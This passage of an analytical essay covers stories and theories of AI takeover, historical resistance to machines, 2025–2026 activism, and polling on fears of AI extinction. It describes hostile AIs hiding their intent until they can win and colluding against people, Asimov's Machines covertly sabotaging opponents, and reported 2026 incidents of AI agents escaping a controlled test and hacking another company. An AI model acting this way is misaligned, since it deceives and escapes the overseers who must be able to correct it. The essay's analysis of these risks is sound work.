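Characters who accept the new order have usually run out of advantages over the machines. Underhill, in "With Folded Hands", gives in because the robots would otherwise operate on his brain. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines plan the world's economy, and a group called the Society for Humanity opposes them. The Machines start to make small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that falls behind schedule. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate, and that with each one some opponent of the Machines loses a job or some influence. Humanity has already lost control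 of its future, which she thinks may be wonderful. The Machines defeat their opponents through these apparent mistakes, whereas in most resistance stories a machine's mistake gives the rebels their chance.

### Would there be a war to fight?

Many theorists who fear AI takeover would find Asimov's version more believable than Skynet, because they think a capable system would not start a war it could lose. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares hostile AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly wait until they see a real chance of winning together. Until then the AIs would behave well, and people would keep giving them more to do. Bostrom's takeover sequence follows the same pattern, so in both accounts a human resistance would have no visible enemy while it could still win.

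Karnofsky's argument does not require superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person can do at a computer, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies. But he assumes that they would work together against people, and his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

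The claim also depends on hostile AIs being patient. Waiting makes sense only for a system whose position will improve. A system that expects its makers to retrain it next month, or expects a stronger rival to appear, might gamble on acting early. It might also misjudge its chances, as human governments often have.

In July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Incidents like this make it likely that people will get some warning of a takeover. They are less reassuring about the most dangerous systems, since people tend to catch the systems that are worst at hiding. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions have them too and still break out quickly.

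Another reason to think an enemy might show itself is that two rational sides can end up in a war that both would rather avoid, as Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Normally they can find a deal that both prefer, because war is destructive. Suppose humans and AI systems are competing for a pot of resources, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the pot to each side (0.5 × 0.8), so any split that gives both sides more than that is better than war.

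Now suppose humans put their chance of winning at 80 percent, while the AI systems put theirs at 70 percent. Humans will refuse anything below 64 percent of the pot and the AI systems anything below 56 percent, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely. Nobody has fought a war like this before or knows how to turn an AI's test scores into odds of victory.

Even when both sides agree on the odds, a deal can fail because one side is getting stronger. Humans would know that AI systems could demand better terms later, which would give humans a reason to attack early. The AI systems would expect this and so have a reason to attack first. An agreement about an off switch would be especially hard to reach, because whoever controls the switch is the stronger party. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly finds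 that, in a simple game, trust and cooperation can last only if the AI would gain less by fighting than by cooperating.

Goldstein considers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He sets aside much stronger ones, which would have no more need to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants. Open war is therefore most plausible when AI systems are strong enough to fight humanity but not strong enough to be sure of winning.

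### What leverage people would have

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fight against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, was about as pessimistic when he asked BBC Science Focus, "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" But a superintelligence might depend on power stations run by humans, and humans never depended on chimpanzees in that way.

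Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, bases its argument on this kind of dependence. Chess players begin with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but a rogue AI would begin with almost nothing while governments and companies held the factories and armies. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb were probably cleverer than Roosevelt and Truman, yet the politicians stayed in charge because only a government could pay to enrich the uranium. New weapons and medicines also need real experiments, which are slow however clever the experimenter is.

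The point about experiments is the strongest. The physicists are a weaker example because most of them wanted their government to win and had no plan to replace it.

Rivalry among AI systems might help people too. A person can win about half the time against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing its moves. Similarly, a rogue AI would face people advised by the second-best AI, which might be only a few months behind. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that billions of capable AI agents may exist by then, and that many of them might want to stop any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents could make a deal that leaves people out. Kraus replies that preventing collusion on that scale might not require AI systems to be perfectly aligned with people.

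Even a successful alliance has risks. People who sided with one AI against another would be in the position of Cortés's local allies, who won their war and ended up under Spanish rule. Rivals can also wreck the world they are fighting over. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the US Marine Corps University website, describes a scenario in which American and Chinese systems destroy each other within hours in 2030 and leave humanity with seventeenth-century technology.

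Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows more precisely when leverage would be enough. Let *d* be the share of its output that an AI would lose without human help, and *c* the share that people could make it lose in a conflict. Let *n* be the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that well off only if *n* is less than *d* + *c*.

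Suppose *d* is 30 percent, *c* is 10 percent and people need 25 percent of the resources. A tolerable deal is possible, because 25 is less than the sum of *d* and *c*, which is 40. Then robots take over most of the work, so *d* falls to 5 percent. The AI's output also grows tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, so *c* falls to 1 percent. People now have to live on less than 6 percent. Better technology might make that possible by getting more out of each acre and each unit of energy. But if *d* and *c* both fell to zero, the AI would have no reason to leave people even that much.

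Competition among AIs for human help makes little difference to this. It raises what they will offer, but never above what the help is worth to them. The leverage also belongs to particular people. If several groups can supply the same chips or labour, they undercut one another and gain nothing. A group that controls something an AI can't get elsewhere may do well, but everybody else then depends on that group's goodwill.

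Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will depend less on people as it improves. The assumption is plausible, because companies have an incentive to automate the remaining human jobs, including those that keep data centres running. If it is right, the optimists' case holds for the early years of very capable AI and gets weaker afterwards. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly considers an AI that humans can punish, then one that has only rivals to fear, and finally one that has no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity.

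Mohseni therefore recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the development of more independent AI. But other people might not agree to a halt.

### De Garis's war between humans

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected that disagreement to kill billions. In a 1989 essay, published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he described superhuman machines as the main political issue of the twenty-first century. He called them "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and thought they could become trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. His fullest account is the book *The Artilect War* (2005), which he later summarised in a conference paper with the same title.

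De Garis predicts that humanity will split over whether to build superintelligent machines he calls "artilects". "Cosmists" want to build them and treat the project almost as a religion, seeing humans as a step toward a higher form of being. "Terrans" are opposed because artilects might come to see people as pests. A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to avoid the conflict by adding machine parts to their brains and becoming artilects themselves, but the Terrans consider them enemies too.

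Terrans would lose if they waited until artilects existed, so they have to attack the Cosmists first, and they accept millions of deaths to save billions of people. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves in advance. This is Goldstein's problem of shifting power, with people on both sides.

De Garis avoids the main weakness of the guerrilla stories by having humans fight other humans rather than machines. He doesn't have to explain how people could beat a superior mind, or why it would blunder, because the war begins before such a mind exists. The war in *Erewhon* is also between humans and also begins before machines become superior.

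De Garis has poor evidence that a war over artilects would kill billions. He extrapolates from the deaths in past major wars, which rose from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. But no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk on artilects are not a representative sample, and de Garis says that most of them, like himself, were highly ambivalent, which makes them unlikely to start a war.

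His camps also leave out anyone who wants to build such machines slowly or under a treaty. In September 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown to keep AI under human control. They can't be Terrans, because they are building the technology, and they aren't Cosmists either, because Cosmists would not ask for a delay.

### What the Luddites wanted

The original Luddites were English textile workers, and many of them used machines every day. Today people often call opponents of a technology "Luddites", which suggests that they fear machines. In Nottinghamshire in 1811, stocking knitters began smashing knitting frames at night in the name of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. The knitting frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier. The knitters were angry with employers who used it to make shoddy stockings, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship and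 paid less than the customary rate. They often left other employers' frames alone.

The popular image fits Yorkshire a little better. Croppers there, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, attacked machines that could replace them. They had first spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws against some of that machinery, but Parliament repealed the laws instead.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking of this kind "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent thousands of soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York. The Luddites were fighting their employers over pay and the right to a trade, and did not think that machines would rule them. Much of today's opposition to AI is about the same issues of pay and work.

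### Opposition to superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The Institute donates to Transformer's publisher. Like the Erewhonians, the signatories want to act before the machines are powerful, but their ban would end if its conditions were met. They also did not have to agree on a story, since people could sign whether they expected extinction or unemployment.

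On September 15, 2026, the Institute brought several of these groups together in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly," which drew nearly 300 people. The main speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

Sanders had been moving towards a story of machine takeover. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (December 2025), he mentioned a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He then discussed the billionaires who own the technology and the nearly 100 million American jobs it could replace, according to a report from his office. In a Senate speech that month, described in Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’*, he asked whether these owners believed they had "the divine right to rule".

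At the Assembly he gave more attention to the machines. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he warned of AI escaping human control and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He told an interviewer the same day that AI was on a "runaway path". He still blamed leaders who chase profits. Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) reports that he challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strong rules.

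Bannon had signed the October 2025 call for a ban, but he distanced himself from people who predict catastrophe. "We're not doomers," he said, before attacking the technology companies' arrogance. Curi reports that he promised Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, while Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI. This disagreement is serious because a ban in one country would do little to stop anyone from building a superintelligence in another.

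De Garis had expected the question of machine rule to dominate politics, as the question of who should own capital once did. Speakers at the Assembly raised both questions together. The audience included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The World Socialist Web Site, in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with what it called the fascist right. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

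The day before the Assembly, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium would let China win the race. But the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs when companies build data centres. Voters can support that bill without an opinion about superintelligence.

On November 9, 2026, activists protested outside Anthropic's offices in Manhattan, and police arrested five of them. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they opposed the company's planned sale of shares, and that one of them, Jonathan Westin, feared the AI industry could crash the global economy.

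Three days later, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Their complaint is much closer to a takeover story. They warn of products "that could kill us all" and of a permanent loss of control, and they quote the companies' own leaders as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads one of the groups, as saying that the companies are "handing over AI research and development to AI itself".

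The legal grounds are more ordinary. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, such as computer systems. A judge can examine a hacked website much more easily than a forecast of extinction. The groups also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work.

State governments have also combined the two kinds of harm. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that such systems share human values.

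## What the public expects: the polls and how to read them

In September 2026, the month Sanders and Bannon shared a platform in Washington, at least five pollsters asked Americans about AI. Depending on which poll it chose, a newspaper that autumn could report that 73, 63 or 33 percent of Americans feared for humanity's survival. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions, and none of them measures the share of Americans who think AI will probably wipe out humanity.

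### Four questions about extinction

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September, 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These figures measure concern, not how likely people think the threat is, and given the words "could potentially", even someone who thinks it barely possible can say they are concerned.

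Public First, a London company polling for the news site Politico, asked people to rate the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent of Americans called that outcome almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The 63 percent in the headlines combines all three groups, and it falls to 37 percent without the "moderate" answers. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, so one person may use it for a 5 percent chance and another for 40 percent.

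Ruth, the invented pharmacist who puts the chance of a robot war at one in a hundred, could reasonably tick "moderate" because the loss would be so large. She would then belong to the majority that The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes as believing AI could wipe out humanity. That description is accurate, but "could" includes very unlikely events, and most people would presumably also say that an asteroid could wipe out humanity.

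In October, pollsters for ABC News and the Washington Post included extinction in a list of possible harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Earlier in the year, a poll for the magazine The Argument asked about the likelihood of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

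| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample (US) | What people rated | Stronger answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood | 27% (likely) | – |
| Politico/Public First | September 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults | Risk | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24 to 27 | 1,202 adults | Concern | 38% (very concerned) | 73% |
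| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 9 to 13 | 2,545 adults | Risk | 33% (high) | – |

In the three autumn polls, roughly a third of American adults gave a seriously worried answer about extinction, whichever question they heard. The shares giving these stronger answers differ by only five points. Some of that agreement may be luck, because being very concerned is not the same as seeing a high risk. But "about a third" is still a better summary than 63 or 73 percent.

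Even two questions about likelihood can produce very different results. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll described by Android Central, 53 percent of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is about twice The Argument's figure from seven months later. Such a large change of opinion is unlikely, especially as other measures of worry about AI were rising. Differences in the answer scales, the surrounding questions and the samples are more likely explanations.

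In the same Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60 percent thought AI was likely to become advanced enough to help solve problems such as curing cancer. Since 60 and 53 add up to 113, at least 13 percent of the sample must have thought both outcomes likely. These people may have been consistent, since AI could help cure cancer and later destroy humanity, but some probably agreed with both dramatic statements without giving either much thought.

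### The same question in six countries

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that, across these countries, between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk very low or non-existent. On average, 12 percent thought destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17 percent, so the average for the other five countries must be about 11 percent.

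Respondents also chose between pausing AI development, because AI was already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing it, because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Between 45 and 51 percent chose the pause. In the United States, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of destruction but only 48 percent chose the pause, so at least 15 percent saw the risk and did not choose to pause. The two results are easy to confuse because both are near half and come from the same survey.

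Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 62.3 percent of French adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, nearly the same share as in America. Much of that figure comes from answers in the middle of the scale, since only 12.2 percent called destruction almost certain. About 43 percent would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer AI, while 40 percent would take risks to stay in the race. Half of French men preferred to stay in the race, compared with 31 percent of women.

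All six countries are rich and Western, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled adults. These results do not contradict Politico's, because a person can like AI and still fear that it will end badly, but they are a good reason not to describe the fear of extinction as worldwide.

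### What people fear more than a takeover

Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried about what people would do with it.

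In the ABC poll, extinction came last of five risks. Some 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent of greater inequality. The item about decisions is the closest to a slow takeover, and its share was nearly twice that for extinction. But it describes individuals who can no longer think for themselves, so respondents might have been thinking of everyday tasks such as homework rather than the future of civilisation.

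Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears shows a similar pattern. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, the first time fears of AI reached the top ten. Corrupt officials came first, as they do every year. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55 percent.

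People who expect extinction do not usually treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two top issues, while about 2 percent thought it likely and did name AI. Overall, 6 percent of voters named AI.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but there are other explanations. They may expect the danger to come long after the next election, or may have given a pollster an answer they had never acted on. They may also feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about another poll, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of where AI is heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

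### How wording changes support for a slowdown

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five American polls on the pace of AI and gives their exact questions. Depending on the poll, 55 to 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down or stop.

The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. In a poll for CBS, YouGov asked what AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development", and 55 percent wanted them to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac's options included stopping or slowing the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77 percent chose one of the two. The random error on the difference between these samples is about four points, so chance does not explain the 22-point gap. Differences in how the two firms find respondents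 may account for some of it. But Quinnipiac's wording also gives people a reason to slow down and presents the delay as temporary, and few people want to oppose checking whether something is safe.

Support for a complete halt varies even more:

- In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause.
- In Politico's poll, 48 percent chose a pause over continued development for the sake of its benefits.
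- In Quinnipiac's, 30 percent chose to stop until safety could be evaluated, but another 47 percent took the milder option of slowing down.
- In the CBS poll, where the option was simply to stop development, 12 percent chose it.

A campaigner could cite the first result and an AI company the last, and neither would be misquoting anyone.

Offering an "unsure" option can also change the results. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults in a four-day poll ending on September 20 whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 percent said good, 13 percent said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. In the CBS poll, the same share, 55 percent, wanted to slow down or stop, but 44 percent wanted to keep the current pace or speed up. Many of the people who look like opponents of a slowdown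 in one poll may have no firm view, and the same is probably true of some supporters. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 percent answered "not sure."

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 71 percent of American adults supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the question was reversed, 37 percent opposed such regulation, although at most 29 percent could have done so if the wording had not affected anyone's answer.

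We can estimate the size of this effect with some algebra. Suppose that everyone has to take a side, that true support is *s* percent, and that the habit of agreeing adds *b* points to whichever statement people read. Then *s* + *b* = 71 and (100 − *s*) + *b* = 37. Adding the equations gives 100 + 2*b* = 108, so *b* is 4 and *s* is 67. Under these assumptions, the original wording exaggerated support by about four points, which is far too little to have created the majority, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

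### Who pays for the polls

The Future of Life Institute published its survey in October 2025, the same month it organised the public call to prohibit superintelligence. A finding that most Americans wanted a pause was useful to that campaign. Nearly three-quarters of respondents also preferred slow, heavily regulated development. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Because of that condition, even someone who expects excellent safeguards and is not worried can agree with the statement.

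The AI Policy Institute, an American group that also favours stricter rules, likewise used forced choices in a June 2026 poll. In a forced choice, people must pick one of the positions on offer, even if they would prefer something in between. This can be a good way to learn what people would give up for safety, because real policies involve trade-offs and nearly everybody likes safety when it requires no sacrifice. But a sponsor can skew the results by pairing its own position with an unattractive alternative. A large majority will support regulation if the choice is between careful regulation and reckless speed, and a large majority would oppose it if the choice were between curing diseases and strangling research with red tape.

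A sponsor's interest is a reason to read the question closely, but it does not make the numbers false. Pollsters who are not campaigning have also found large majorities in favour of caution. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73 percent put safe development ahead of keeping America's lead. News organisations also have an interest in a striking headline. Quinnipiac put the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival in the title of its release, although the finding that people worry more about human misuse is at least as informative about what Americans expect.

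### When people expect it

Most of these polls give no date, so a respondent who calls extinction almost certain could mean within ten years or within a thousand. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, whose warning made news in September, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of Americans chose "almost certain". These respondents may have been thinking of a much longer period than Hubinger was, so they aren't necessarily more pessimistic than he is.

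Some surveys have asked about timing. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction over the next 10 years and, separately, over the next 50. The 2023 AIMS survey asked when various kinds of AI would arrive. Half of those who gave a forecast for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings of its own, expected it within five years, or by about 2028. In the same survey, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

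These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. People made them within months of ChatGPT's release, when many had just had their first conversation with a machine that seemed to understand them. The forecasts show that ordinary people already thought advanced AI could arrive in their lifetimes, though they may not have thought about what sentience would involve.

### Which groups expect the worst

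In a Swedish study from 2025, about a third of respondents expected outcomes such as an uncontrollable superintelligence. A figure like that could mean that nearly everyone is slightly inclined to expect such outcomes, or that a minority expects almost everything about AI to go wrong while the majority expects very little of it to. The study used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in a set of answers, which can help distinguish between these possibilities.

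An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that 31 percent of people expect an uncontrollable superintelligence and 35 percent expect mass unemployment. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, about 11 percent of people would expect both (0.31 × 0.35). But suppose that 18 percent actually do. The method looks for a small number of groups that would explain the surplus. Here, two groups fit:

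| | Share of population | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence | Expect mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Within each group the two answers are unrelated, and the groups' combined answers match all the totals. The software then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Somebody who expects both disasters has about a 92 percent chance of being a pessimist.

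Real surveys have many more questions, and researchers usually try different numbers of groups and keep the number that best balances accuracy against simplicity. They also choose the groups' names. The people in a "pessimist" group have never met and may not think of themselves as pessimists, so treating the groups as political camps would be a mistake. The method also doesn't explain why people belong to one group or another.

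Polls differ on whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, also found more concern about AI's pace among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in late May, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Young adults may have changed their minds over the summer, or the results may differ because the polls used different age groups. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less favourable that year after two years of improvement, with the largest decline among the young.

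In Chapman's research, people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Familiarity may reassure people, or worried people may avoid AI. Trust in whoever runs the technology may also matter.

### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

Some events in the summer of 2026 resembled those in takeover stories. OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew. Hendrix also lists intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of American AI laboratories signed a letter asking for international coordination and a slower pace. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. A few days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

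Many Americans noticed these appeals from the industry, and 69 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had been following the story. About half of Americans told Public First that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. French respondents gave almost identical answers about the laboratories' staff.

The best evidence of how the public responded to all this comes from pollsters who had asked the same question earlier in the year, not from September's results alone.

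Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, according to an earlier release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent. The drop in the harm figure is well within the margin of error and, if anything, is evidence against the view that the summer frightened people. However, the question concerns daily life, and someone who had just become afraid of extinction might still find AI useful for writing emails.

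In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance. It may also be the start of a trend, but we would need later polls to tell.

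In early May, YouGov's poll for The Economist found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In early October, 71 percent of registered voters thought so. But the gap between the parties seems to have widened. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. By October, the figures were 82 and 59 percent, a gap of 23 points.

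The comparison is imperfect because the October sample included only registered voters. But the gap grew by 18 points, and if each party group had about 400 people, chance alone would rarely change it by more than nine. Other pollsters' results fit the same pattern. Fox News found in January that 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. When AP-NORC asked about the development of AI in September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent.

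Party politics is a plausible cause. Trump called the danger a hoax in mid-September, and Democrats made his resistance to regulation an issue in the midterm elections. People who had no strong view of AI in May may have adopted the views of politicians they already supported. If so, the warnings and the argument over them did affect opinion, but mostly by dividing people by party. The division does not extend to every question. In Politico's poll, taken days after the quarrel began, the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent, thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But in the ABC poll a month later, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

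Much of the shift in opinion against AI came before the agents escaped. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. That 14-point rise is much larger than any change in the Quinnipiac or Reuters/Ipsos comparisons for the summer. Chapman also surveyed people in the spring, so AI had entered its top ten fears before most of the year's alarming news.

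*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, has the most careful before-and-after design. It compares answers to the same questions from 1,330 adults surveyed between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 surveyed between June 16 and July 19. The second wave ended before the staff letter, the resignation and Amodei's appeal, so any change between the two waves cannot be a response to those events. In the first wave, 78 percent of adults had already heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about it. A third wave with the same questions would show whether that agreement lasted through the autumn.

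## Whether science fiction shapes what people expect

Only 11 percent of American adults in a March 2020 survey mentioned science fiction when asked for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, although critics of takeover stories often blame films for the fears that pollsters record. In the survey of 1,936 people, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

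Whether people mention a film does not show whether it has affected them, though. Researchers have three main explanations of how science fiction might influence an audience, and each predicts something different.

### How a film might affect its audience

Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed in the 1970s to explain the effects of television, holds that years of watching one kind of story make people think the real world resembles it. If the theory is right, Ruth, the invented pharmacist who puts the chance of a robot war at one in a hundred, would have given a lower figure had she spent her evenings watching romantic comedies. Heavy viewers of science fiction should fear AI more than light viewers do, whether or not anyone has just mentioned a film. The effect should also depend on which science fiction they watch, since someone raised on R2-D2 and WALL-E might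 come to expect friendly machines.

Priming has a briefer effect. If a pollster asks Ruth about *The Terminator* just before asking how likely a robot takeover is, she might say three in a hundred, then go back to one in a hundred the next day. Researchers can test for this by randomizing the order of the questions. The reminder should have the largest effect on people who have seen a lot of science fiction.

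The sociologist William Gamson offered a different account in 1992, which Vicsek and Pinter apply to AI. In his view, people draw on films, news and their own experience when they think and talk, and pick whatever suits the conversation. Ruth describes a war with robots because the film gave her a scene to describe, but she might put the chance of such a war at one in a hundred even if she had never seen the film. Hughes and Kitzinger, who studied British focus groups on new technologies, found that people used fiction more to illustrate a point than as a source of facts. If Gamson is right, people will often cite films, including ones they have not seen, but citing a film will have little to do with believing it.

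### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, call these weapons "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using film imagery to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and described on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would be reminded of the films, and the other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

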